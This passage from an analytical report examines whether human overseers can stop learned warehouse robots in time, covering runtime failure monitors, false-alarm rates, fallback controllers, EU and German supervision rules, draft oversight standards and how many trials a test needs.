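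The second assumption fails for individual movements, and people's predictions are poor even for whole tasks. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 112 people information about robots doing 16 household tasks, then a video of each attempt. When participants had seen the robot's estimated success rate, their confidence ratings predicted the outcome 61.9% of the time. No other kind of information, such as descriptions of likely failures, significantly improved these predictions.

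The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better than the participants. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers counted neutral ratings as predictions of failure. The robots' unpredictable failures also limit how accurate anyone can be. And the participants were laypeople, whereas a warehouse overseer might watch the same robot for months. For planning, she often only needs to know which crate the robot is fetching and which aisle it will use, but that doesn't help her judge whether the arm's next movement will hit someone.

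The third assumption does not hold for many task failures, but it is only weaker for injuries. Engineers can compare a conventional robot arm's movements with its programmed path, but a learned policy can grasp a crate in many acceptable ways, so an unusual movement may be harmless. A run can also look normal after it has become hopeless. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) rewound failed runs in a simulator and let the robot continue from each saved moment. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained any moment from which the policy still had roughly an even chance of succeeding by itself. Where the robot later dropped the object, the last such moment came a median of 34 steps before the drop, which would be 1.7 seconds at 20 steps a second.

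An overseer can see that a robot arm is too close to someone's head without understanding the policy that controls it, because distance, speed and force are dangerous or safe whatever the policy's goal. This is the best argument for human oversight of learned policies, but it limits the overseer to judging quantities that a scanner can measure faster than she can.

### How runtime monitors work

A runtime monitor is software that watches a robot in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when it predicts failure. It first turns some signal into a score, with higher values meaning that failure is more likely. Researchers have tried several signals:

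- Camera images: the monitor compares the current scene with scenes from earlier successful and failed runs.
- Internal features: a small network reads the policy's own features. The *SAFE* monitor does this in less than a millisecond.
- Consistency: the monitor checks whether successive chunks contradict each other. One such method generated 256 alternative chunks at every step, which took 1.45 seconds in tests by Xu and colleagues, too slow for their real robots.
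- Predicted results: the monitor by Liu and colleagues estimates what the scene will look like after the proposed movements and scores that as well, before the robot carries them out.

A score of 0.7 means little by itself, so the monitor then needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Both SAFE and FAIL-Detect, the monitor by Xu and colleagues, set this threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms.

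In a simplified version, the manufacturer records 99 successful runs that it did not use to train the monitor, and notes the peak score in each. It wants the monitor to flag at most 5% of successful runs, so it sorts the 99 peaks from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 95th. When the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions, the new peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

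The real monitors use a threshold that changes during the run, roughly the average score of successful runs at each moment plus a margin. The threshold changes because a score that is normal during a difficult grasp might indicate a problem when the arm should be at rest.

This guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures, so a monitor that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit while catching only about 5% of the failures. The guarantee also depends on the new run being "equally likely" to take any place in the order, which requires conditions similar to those of the calibration runs. If the warehouse changes its lighting or buys shinier crates, all the scores may rise and the calculation no longer applies.

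Xu and colleagues saw this happen on real robots when they set thresholds under familiar conditions and then gave the robots a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a towel in a new colour. With most scoring methods, the monitors became much less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a warehouse company can collect those runs only after the conditions have changed. In simulations by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a monitor modelled on SAFE had a target false alarm rate of 5% but reached 26.5% in testing.

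Podolinsky and colleagues address the missing guarantee on failures. They calibrate with both failed and successful runs, looking for a threshold that limits false alarms and ensures the monitor catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. If the data can't support both targets, the method returns no threshold, as happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the target. An assessor should prefer this to a method that always returns a threshold, because the lack of a threshold shows before sale that the monitor isn't good enough. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every test that produced a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86% of such tests, even though the limits were loose, at 15 to 50%.

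### How early the alarm comes

An alarm can help an overseer prevent an accident only if it comes early enough. Many papers report how early in a run the monitor raises its alarm, but not how long before the failure. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California measured warning time more directly. They had a robot arm carry boxes on a flat tray at full speed. When a box fell off, they replayed the run with an emergency stop at different moments to find the last moment at which stopping still kept the box on the tray. They counted any later alarm as an error.

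| Monitor | Robots and tasks | Accuracy | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | One real arm on 13 tasks, plus simulations | Ranked failed runs above successful ones 78% of the time on new simulated tasks | Sometimes before the failure; in two real examples, after the robot froze or the object slipped |
| Xu and colleagues | Two real arms folding a towel or cleaning up a spill, plus four simulated tasks | About 74% on real robots and 76% in simulation | Often as the failure happens, for example when the gripper loses its hold |
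| Shangguan and colleagues | One real arm carrying boxes on a tray, plus simulations | 96% on real runs, counting late alarms as errors | Usually just before the last moment at which a stop works |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Eight real and 228 simulated tasks | On real robots, caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones | By the labelled moment of failure |

The accuracy figures aren't comparable. The figure for Xu and colleagues is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, for the best scoring method in each setting. The shares for Podolinsky and colleagues are averages over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Their result is the most worrying for oversight, because on new tasks the monitor caught only about a quarter of failures in time, even when it could raise many false alarms.

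*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which proposes a rival monitor, found SAFE slower than its developers' examples suggest. One version raised its alarm late on average in three of four settings. In the worst setting named, the delay was 27% of the run's length, or more than five seconds in a 20-second run. In the tray experiment, FAIL-Detect flagged every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Rivals may not test a monitor at its best, but a manufacturer that installed FAIL-Detect on a faster robot without retesting it could get the same result.

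Warning time also depends on the kind of failure. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that long tasks fail in a "slow spiral", with signs of trouble long before the end. That is plausible for a robot that keeps missing its grasp. But in one tray run the box fell after 0.86 seconds, so an overseer who needed two seconds to react could not have prevented the fall, however early the alarm came. The tray robot's software instead slowed the arm automatically as the risk rose. The arm finished in 1.3 seconds. The planned time was 1.2 seconds, and moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. The failures that leave an overseer enough time to react are probably the less dangerous ones, such as a robot stuck in front of a shelf.

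### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of the warehouse robot's runs fail. The monitor catches 95% of these failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, there are 100 failures and 95 of them trigger an alarm, but so do 495 of the 9,900 good runs. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The monitor is accurate, but most of its alarms are false because it wrongly flags a small share of the many good runs. If the overseer's robots make 200 runs in a shift, she gets about 12 alarms, two of them real. The monitor misses about one failure every ten shifts.

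Laboratory tests can hide this problem because researchers include plenty of failures to study. The real-robot data for *SAFE* contain 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each task. At that failure rate, 95% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be real. For even half the alarms in the warehouse to be real, the manufacturer would have to reduce false alarms from 5% to just under 1% of successful runs. An assessor should therefore ask how often the robot fails in normal use before giving any weight to a monitor's accuracy.

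The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. Ten false alarms a shift matter little if each one slows the arm for a second, but if each one calls the overseer, she may learn to dismiss them, which is a form of complacency. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how much time is lost when every alarm makes the robot stop and restart the task. In their main tests, even a monitor that caught every failure would waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0 to 3.3% of good runs. None of the real monitors they tried clearly saved time in those tests, although one did in some tests with a less reliable policy. Replacing the restart with a short recovery movement reduced the extra time by a factor of 3 to 13.

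These losses include only time and restarts. A warehouse company could reasonably accept far more false alarms to prevent one crushed hand. But the monitors mostly predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt somebody. A robot can fail by dropping a crate in an empty aisle without injuring anyone, and it can complete a delivery after knocking over a worker. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about a method that estimates the risk of task failure, and concludes that calling a person complements physical safety mechanisms but can't replace them.

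### Who decides when the person steps in

Researchers who train robots by human correction have compared two ways of starting an intervention. In human-triggered ("human-gated") intervention, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever she thinks it necessary. In robot-triggered ("robot-gated") intervention, she does something else until the robot's software calls her. ThriftyDAgger, for example, calls a person when it estimates a high risk of failure or when disagreement among several copies of the policy indicates that the situation is new.

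The user study in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) shows how responding to a robot's request for help differs from monitoring robots continuously. Under robot-triggered intervention, participants played a card-matching game until a robot needed help. Under human-triggered intervention, they had to watch all the robots continuously. The researchers scored participants on both completed robot tasks and matched cards. This is a sensible way to measure how productive a person can be with several robots, but participants got no credit for noticing a danger that no robot reported.

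Robot-triggered intervention lets one person oversee more robots, but, as with the robotaxis, the robot doesn't call for help if its policy is confidently wrong and the monitor's score stays low. Human-triggered intervention can catch such an error if the person is looking at the right screen. Jiang and colleagues conclude from their tunnel experiment that operators need both kinds of intervention. Article 14(4) also supports having both, because an overseer who could act only when called could hardly decide for herself to stop the robot.

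Either way, the intervention can go wrong. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a remote operator picked up objects that a robot had dropped or failed to detect, but then made two robots collide while moving one back to its starting position. *Body and Soul* (2026) used an AI model as the supervisor, and the model intervened in all 11 tasks that the robot's policy completed alone but failed under supervision. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. In another case, the model told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

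Those three missed grasps came from a badly designed tool, which the developers can fix, but they still show why an assessor should test what happens after the takeover as well as how quickly it starts. *Physical AI* calls for a defined transition of control and a limit on the handover delay. The warehouse robot's manufacturer should at least specify whether the arm holds still during the handover and what it does if the joystick is in the wrong position.

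### Automatic fallback controllers

A manufacturer can also leave the person out of the urgent part. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine while a simpler one stands by. The design has three parts:

- the complex controller, such as a learned policy, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify;
- the safety controller, which does little but which engineers have proved safe under stated assumptions;
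- the decision module, which switches to the safety controller before it is too late.

"Too late" here means after the robot has left its last recoverable state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can take over and keep the machine within its safe limits from then on. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a picker who is standing still, and its safety controller brakes at 1.5 m/s². The robot needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the scanner and the decision module together take 0.2 seconds, it travels another 0.3 metres before braking starts. The scanner must therefore detect the picker at least 1.05 metres ahead, plus a margin. The overseer in the earlier braking example needed 4.5 metres.

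The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't require proving anything about the learned policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version already used in aircraft, Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground by making the aircraft roll and pull up in a preset manoeuvre.

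For mobile robots, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, combined several safety controllers with a driving policy learned by imitation. The system stayed safe when they introduced faults. They note that the learned policy can act freely only within the region that engineers have certified, so a cautious estimate of that region makes the safety controllers take over needlessly. In the traditional design, a takeover is also permanent. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it. They applied their design to systems including a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

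The proof is limited because the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The safety controller and decision module must run correctly in every cycle and receive correct information. If the picker is kneeling behind a shelf where the scanner can't detect him, nothing triggers the safety controller to brake. Engineers can also prove properties of a braking robot more easily than those of an arm holding a crate. Shangguan and colleagues chose a learned monitor partly because friction and contact between the box and the tray are hard to model accurately. A Simplex design could therefore protect pickers from the moving base more convincingly than from a slipping load.

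Some newer fallbacks have no such proof. *AEGIS* hands control to a stronger learned policy when it predicts failure. This may rescue more deliveries, but an assessor then has two unverified policies to examine instead of one. Google DeepMind (2026) tests whether the reasoning model in Gemini Robotics 2 refuses unsafe commands, asks for human help when uncertain and stops the robot if someone comes too close. These abilities are useful, but a learned model that detects people and triggers the stop is not a simple verified controller, and under the Machinery Regulation it could be the component that makes a robot high-risk.

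### Is a fallback human oversight?

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, so an automatic safety controller can't satisfy it alone. If the controller brakes for a picker while the overseer is out of the room, no person has overseen the stop. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the controller provides control, and a person exercises oversight by setting its limits or looking into why it braked.

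Recital 73 calls for constraints that the system cannot override, so the legislators evidently regarded such devices as part of good oversight. The manufacturer could fairly cite this in its defence, along with the fact that people chose the braking distance and the speed limit. But the recital also calls for mechanisms that help a person decide whether to intervene, which would be pointless if the fallback were enough.

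The fallback should act when the overseer can't meet the timing condition, but it doesn't replace her judgement. She can still keep the robot away from wet crates, cancel a job that is going wrong slowly, or take the robot out of service after its third emergency braking in an hour. A safety controller that checks only distance and speed can't do any of these things. The fallback can also give her more time, because once the robot has stopped in a safe state, she may have minutes to decide what to do next.

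An assessor can check whether the design leaves these decisions to the overseer. The overseer should be able to trigger the fallback and see on the console each time it acts, and the learned policy should not be able to switch it off. The assessor can also check the rule for restarting. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is near and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. In a warehouse, this would save the overseer many trivial decisions. But if a picker has knelt behind a shelf, the model could wrongly treat the aisle as clear and restart the robot before anyone has checked where he is.

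## Whether the ability to intervene can be tested

To test whether the warehouse overseer could stop the robot in time, an assessor needs a precise requirement. Article 14 isn't precise enough, but some rules for autonomous machines and vehicles are more detailed.

### The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a supervisor as "a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery", which is almost circular. More usefully, it defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and gives the machine limited orders. A supervisor may therefore look away some of the time.

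The Regulation can allow this because it defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that, in autonomous mode, ensures "all the essential safety functions" in its area without an operator's permanent interaction. A warehouse robot that needed its overseer's constant attention to avoid hitting pickers would not meet the definition. The machinery must also work in an enclosed zone with perimeter protection, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

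The supervisor still has a part in dealing with danger, because section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires the machine to alert her to "unforeseen or dangerous situations". The section sets no time limit for the alert or for her response.

An assessor can check much of section 3.2.4 by inspecting the robot and its console, but some of it depends on what a person notices, understands and does:

| Requirement | What inspection can show | What only trials with people can show |
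|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position and state | Whether the console accepts any other order | Nothing further |
| Her orders work only if she can see the robot and its working area and the protective devices are operational | What happens when the assessor covers a camera or disconnects the scanner | Whether she notices a picker who is visible on the screen |
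| The information gives her "a complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation and movement | Camera coverage, delay and errors in the displayed position | Whether she knows what the robot is doing after a minute spent on another one |
| The robot alerts her when she needs to intervene | Whether known hazards trigger an alert | Whether she understands the alert and acts in time |
| The robot cannot operate while the supervisory function is inactive | Whether it stops when the console is switched off | Nothing further |

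A robot that passes the check on inactive consoles might still run with the console on and nobody at it, because the text requires the function to be active, not a supervisor to be present. The word "unforeseen" causes a different problem, because an assessor can't stage a situation that nobody has foreseen. She can, however, choose one that the manufacturer didn't use in its own tests.

Section 3.2.4 includes stopping among the actions available only when the supervisor can see the machine. Taken literally, this would prevent her from stopping the robot remotely after its camera failed, which is when she would most want to. The restriction makes more sense for starting and moving the robot. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the robot stop automatically when the video or the scanner fails.

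### Technical supervision in Germany

Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since 2021. The German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the initial approach as technical supervision without a driver or remote driving. According to the US Library of Congress (2021), the vehicle may operate only in an area that the competent state authority has approved. It must obey the traffic rules by itself and be able to bring itself into a minimal-risk state.

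The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. More than three penalty points on her record disqualify her.

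The supervisor may use assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor industry. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, including on significant changes to the vehicle or its driving function. The training ends with a practical exam on dealing with simulated malfunctions. This exam does test the ability to intervene, although the ordinance's section on supervision doesn't set a number of malfunctions, a time limit or a pass mark. Oddly, the section expressly requires the exam only for assistants. The supervisor must complete her own training successfully, but the section doesn't specify how the manufacturer should judge that.

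The ordinance is more precise about the vehicle. When giving way, for example, the vehicle must normally keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds with whoever has priority. Testers may deliberately cause faults in its equipment or take it outside its intended operating area. The test cases must be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver, but there is no such benchmark for the supervisor.

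The vehicle's registered keeper must prove that someone can deactivate the driving function at any time in the approved area, and the authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer guaranteed. This requirement concerns the means of intervening, and an assessor could check it by measuring the connection along every route.

The rule on restarting would be useful in a warehouse. Before the supervisor lets a vehicle leave its minimal-risk state, she must investigate what triggered the state and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must be removed from the road immediately, and she investigates afterwards. A vehicle without conventional controls can leave the state only when she initiates it. Under a similar rule, the warehouse robot couldn't set off again by itself while a picker was kneeling behind a shelf.

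The Machinery Regulation has more detail on the supervisor's console, and the German ordinance on the supervisor's qualifications. Both require the machine itself to deal with immediate danger, which is probably why their rules on supervision don't specify a reaction time.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A figure for reaction time could instead come from a standard. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The draft is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

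The German standards body sells the draft and publishes its table of contents separately, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Several of the headings concern problems that Article 14 leaves open:

- "Reaction timeframe";
- "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention";
- "Overload and conflict";
- "Testing for automation bias";
- "Safe state transition".

Other headings separate retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. This is encouraging, because they are very different jobs when the system being overseen is a robot.

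But the contents list contains only headings, so an assessor can't use it as a test. The clause on reaction timeframe could set a maximum time, require the provider to calculate one, or do something else. The heading about infeasibility doesn't specify what a provider must do if nobody can intervene in time.

The draft's name and number have also changed, so it is easy to look up the wrong document. In late 2025, Part 1 of the framework was still meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. In March 2026, the Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), listed Part 3 as covering transparency and human oversight. By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 1 as covering only logging.

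DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and held the public enquiry until 7 October. In October 2025, the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted a shortcut for delayed AI standards. A draft covered by the shortcut can skip the formal vote if its enquiry has a positive outcome, and the committee then deals with comments in the next version. The announcement doesn't list all the drafts covered, so it is unclear whether this one qualifies. If it does, a reviewer who objected that the clause on reaction time was too vague might have to wait for the second edition.

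CEN and CENELEC were aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026, but the human oversight standard now looks unlikely to meet that date. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date of a companion standard, whose enquiry began three months before the one on human oversight.

ISO/IEC's international draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was open for public enquiry in Germany until February 2026. Such guidance may help a manufacturer design a test, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity in EU law unless a European standard adopts it and the Official Journal cites that standard.

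### Why an AI Act standard can count for machinery

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but they can still show that it doesn't. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

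A standard normally supports conformity with the law it was written for. The 2026 amendment makes a temporary exception for AI in machinery, because standards for the Machinery Regulation's future AI requirements don't exist yet. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's, so standards written for the AI Act should fit them reasonably well.

The European Union therefore added a paragraph to Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation. A high-risk AI system that complies with the relevant AI Act standards, or with common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, also gets the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. This lasts until the Official Journal cites machinery standards on AI or the Commission adopts common specifications for AI in machinery. According to the recitals, the aim is to avoid a legal gap and keep the dates of the two laws aligned.

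The arrangement covers only the machinery requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". Section 3.2.4, on the supervisory function, applies to autonomous mobile machinery whether or not it contains high-risk AI, so following the oversight standard probably wouldn't create a presumption that the console meets that section.

The presumption also makes the wording of the oversight standard more important. If the clause on reaction time turned out to require only that the provider write down a figure, doing so would be enough for the presumption to apply, and the authority would have to show that the figure was too optimistic.

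### The Spanish "forced error" test

Some authorities are offering their own advice until the standards are ready. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a non-binding guide to Article 14, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). It plans to update the guide to reflect the 2026 amendment.

The guide suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer runs this mode before putting the system into service and during training, and analyses how people respond. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the right dose.

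In a test of the warehouse robot, the software could propose a route through aisle 7 while a picker is on a ladder there. To test oversight of movement, the manufacturer could make the arm swing towards a dummy. Either test would be better evidence than a signed statement that the overseer has read about automation bias, because it would record what she did.

AESIA wants forced errors only in test environments, since a forced error in normal operation could cause a real one, but the EDPS checklist described earlier recommends introducing artificial anomalies regularly where it is safe. AESIA's rule is sensible for insulin, but overseers will usually know they are in a test. AESIA's guide also sets no number of errors, time limit or pass mark. Its list of technical documents includes manuals that describe the forced-error function but omits the results of using it, so a provider could complete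 the list without recording whether anyone had caught an error.

The rest of the guide is harder to apply to robots. It usually recommends "human-in-the-loop" oversight for high-risk systems, in which a person intervenes in every action. It is less favourable to "human-on-the-loop" oversight, which it describes as intervention after the event with the possibility of reversing the action. But a person can't approve tens of arm movements a second, and an injury such as a crushed hand can't be reversed. Neither description covers a person who watches a movement and stops it halfway, though the guide requires a way to deactivate the system immediately under both.

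### A requirement that an assessor could test

A testable requirement has to include everything that could change the result. It could take this form: when a named hazard arises, a named kind of overseer, with a stated workload and link, brings the robot to a safe state in time with at least a stated probability. For the warehouse, the manufacturer might fill it in like this:

| Element | Example |
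|---|---|
| Hazard | A picker steps out from behind a shelf and stops 5 metres ahead of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s |
| Overseer | Someone who has completed the manufacturer's training and is in the second hour of a shift |
| Workload | Five robots that together call for help once a minute, for 30 seconds each time |
| Link | At most 0.25 seconds' delay each way |
| Safe state | The robot stands still before it reaches the picker |
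| Required probability | At least 99% |

This claim can be checked with simple arithmetic, and it is almost certainly wrong. With the brakes from the earlier example, the overseer has to press stop within 2.3 seconds of the first sign on her screen. If she needs 2 seconds to react, she must be looking at the right feed within 0.3 seconds of that sign. But her calls leave her only six seconds a minute for each robot. If she uses those six seconds in one stretch, she will stop the robot in time in about one case out of ten.

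Lowering the speed to 0.5 m/s would give her about 9.3 seconds to press stop, but she would still be in time for only about one hazard in five, because she would usually be looking elsewhere. The manufacturer would have to add a reliable alarm, give her much less to do, or leave this hazard to the scanner. The manufacturer can work this out from the specification before running any trials.

The required probability depends on how often the overseer is the last protection. Suppose pickers step in front of the robots 1,000 times a year and the scanner misses one of them. If the overseer fails in 1% of the missed cases, the warehouse can expect one collision every 100 years. If she fails in half of them, it can expect one every two years. If the scanner missed only one case in 100,000, an overseer who failed half the time would still allow an average of only one collision every 200 years.

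This calculation holds only if the trials use hazards that the scanner misses. A picker who leans into the robot's path above the scanner's beam may also be harder to see on camera than one standing in the middle of the aisle. An overseer who succeeds with easy cases may therefore do much worse with the hazards the scanner misses.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the overseer stops the robot in time in all 300 trials. This doesn't prove that she never fails. If her true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be:

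0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be just under 5%, and at a higher failure rate it would be lower. Such a result therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials without a failure, which gives 3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

The number of trials rises quickly as the requirement gets stricter:

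| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The manufacturer has to choose in advance the number of trials and how many failures are allowed. If it kept running trials after each failure until the results looked good, the confidence level would no longer be correct.

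A strict test also rejects many good arrangements. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is about 22%. At 0.1%, it is about 74%. To pass reliably, a manufacturer therefore needs either a failure rate far below the limit or a longer test that permits some failures.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Three hundred trials with one overseer may reveal a lot about how reliably she intervenes, but little about the colleague who takes over at night. If 29 randomly chosen overseers were tested and all passed, that would support the claim that fewer than 10% of overseers would fail. The test should therefore use many people and spread the trials across shifts, aisles and levels of workload.

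Spreading out the staged hazards takes time. With one per shift, 300 trials require 300 shifts, so ten overseers working five shifts a week would need six weeks. That is a long time for one hazard, but not impossible. Staging 30 hazards a day would be much quicker, but an overseer who sees one every few minutes isn't doing the job the specification describes.

### Why briefed participants do better

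People who know they are being tested watch more closely. They may also know what to look for, and they get practice from one trial to the next. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers who had already taken over control once were about a second faster the next time.

A one-second difference in reaction time can reverse the result of a test. Suppose an overseer reacts in 1.8 seconds when briefed and 2.8 seconds during an ordinary shift. If the limit is 2.3 seconds, she passes every trial but reacts too late when a picker is in danger. More trials don't correct this, because they all have the same bias.

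Briefed trials are still useful for rejecting a design. If overseers who are expecting a hazard can't stop the robot in time, tired ones who aren't expecting it will hardly do better. To support a claim about how overseers perform in normal work, the company would have to stage hazards on days they don't know in advance. It can still tell them when they start the job that there will be such drills.

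### What a software update does to the result

A trial tests the overseer together with the version of the robot she was watching. If the manufacturer retrains the policy but leaves the brakes, network and stop button unchanged, earlier measurements of those parts remain valid. But what the overseer sees before an accident may change. An arm that used to hesitate before dropping a crate might now drop it without warning, and the old trials would then overstate the time she has to intervene.

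The law doesn't automatically require a new test. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Machinery Regulation has a similar concept. It includes digital changes, but a change counts only if it is unplanned and creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need further protective measures. A manufacturer that planned monthly retraining from the start could argue that no update is a substantial modification. Its legal documents might then remain valid even though its evidence about the overseer is for a policy that no robot runs any more.

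Germany is stricter about driverless vehicles, because changes made after approval need the federal motor transport authority's permission before use. The Spanish guide's insulin-pump example emphasizes new versions of the data or model in its description of training and evaluation, but this is only advice.

A manufacturer that updated its policy monthly and repeated every test after each update would need about ten trials a day to rule out a 1% failure rate for just one hazard. It could reduce the work by keeping the hazard independent of the policy, for example with a speed limit that the policy can't change. It could also run 59 trials after a minor update to rule out a 5% failure rate, and repeat the full test if anything about the robot's behaviour near people had changed. The records should show an assessor which version each trial used.

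### The argument against relying on a level or a role

None of these tests uses the robot's level of automation or the overseer's supervisory role as a measure of success. The case against treating either as evidence of compliance has three premises:

1. Oversight is effective only if the overseer can bring the robot to a safe state in time, often enough for the risk.
2. Levels of automation and supervisory control theory identify variables that affect this, but set no thresholds for them.
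3. A learned policy can cause hazards that nobody listed in advance.

It follows that a level of automation or a description of the overseer's role can't by itself show that oversight is effective.

This almost follows from the first two premises alone. The earlier robots A and B had the same level of automation and their overseers had the same role, but only one overseer could stop her robot in time. The third premise is needed because, if a robot's hazards were all known, the industry could test each one at a given level and workload, and manufacturers could then cite that level as shorthand for the results. With a learned policy, those results would not cover any hazard that nobody had tested.

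A manufacturer could reject the first premise because Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. If a scanner prevents collisions, the overseer may have only slow problems left to handle, such as a robot that keeps misplacing crates. She could deal with those by reading the logs every evening, so requiring her to succeed within seconds would be pointless.

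This objection is right about many hazards, and it narrows the premise, because the overseer needs to be fast only where the manufacturer relies on her to prevent a sudden injury. But "particularly" doesn't mean "only", and the manufacturer still has to identify the hazards that the scanner doesn't control. If the scanner can't detect a crate hanging above a picker's head, someone or something else has to keep it from falling on him. "In time" also matters for slow problems, since an evening review is too late if a badly placed crate will fall at noon.

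**Proportionality.** Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks and the context, so a single reaction time for surgical robots, warehouse robots and recruitment software would make no sense. It may therefore seem unfair to fault the frameworks, as in the second premise, for lacking something that the law doesn't call for.

Testing the ability to intervene doesn't require a universal threshold. The safety-distance formula for machines is the same for every scanner, but each installation gets its own distance because speeds and stopping times differ. Oversight could work the same way, with a common method and a separate threshold for each hazard. Proportionality requires something like this, because nobody can judge whether a two-second delay is proportionate without knowing how much time is available and how bad the injury would be. Supervisory control theory can help with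 the calculation, for example by estimating how long a call to the operator waits, but someone still has to set the acceptable limit.

The objection to the third premise is that a robot can injure people in only a few ways, even if the causes are endless. It can hit someone, crush them, drop something on them or make them fall. An engineer can limit speed, force and distance without knowing why the policy might misbehave, and an assessor can test whether the overseer can prevent each kind of injury. Besides, ordinary machines also fail in ways their designers didn't expect.

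This is largely convincing for the robot's moving base, because the braking distance is the same whether the policy has misclassified a picker as a shelf or failed to detect him. It is less convincing for the arm, where the cause of a failure affects how much warning the overseer gets. She has several seconds if a crate slowly slips from the gripper, but none if the gripper suddenly releases it. Both count as a dropped load, but a test with the slow slip provides no evidence about the sudden release. The third premise is therefore strongest where contact and loads make the danger hard to predict, and the manufacturer should keep adding new kinds of failure to the test as it discovers them.

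Someone could accept all three premises and still deny that compliance requires a tested success rate. Much of EU product law requires the provider to follow a process of identifying risks, choosing measures, documenting them and correcting them after accidents. An assessor could check whether the provider did this properly without setting a success threshold for the overseer. Manufacturers would know what to do, and no one would have to stage 300 near-collisions to measure a success rate.

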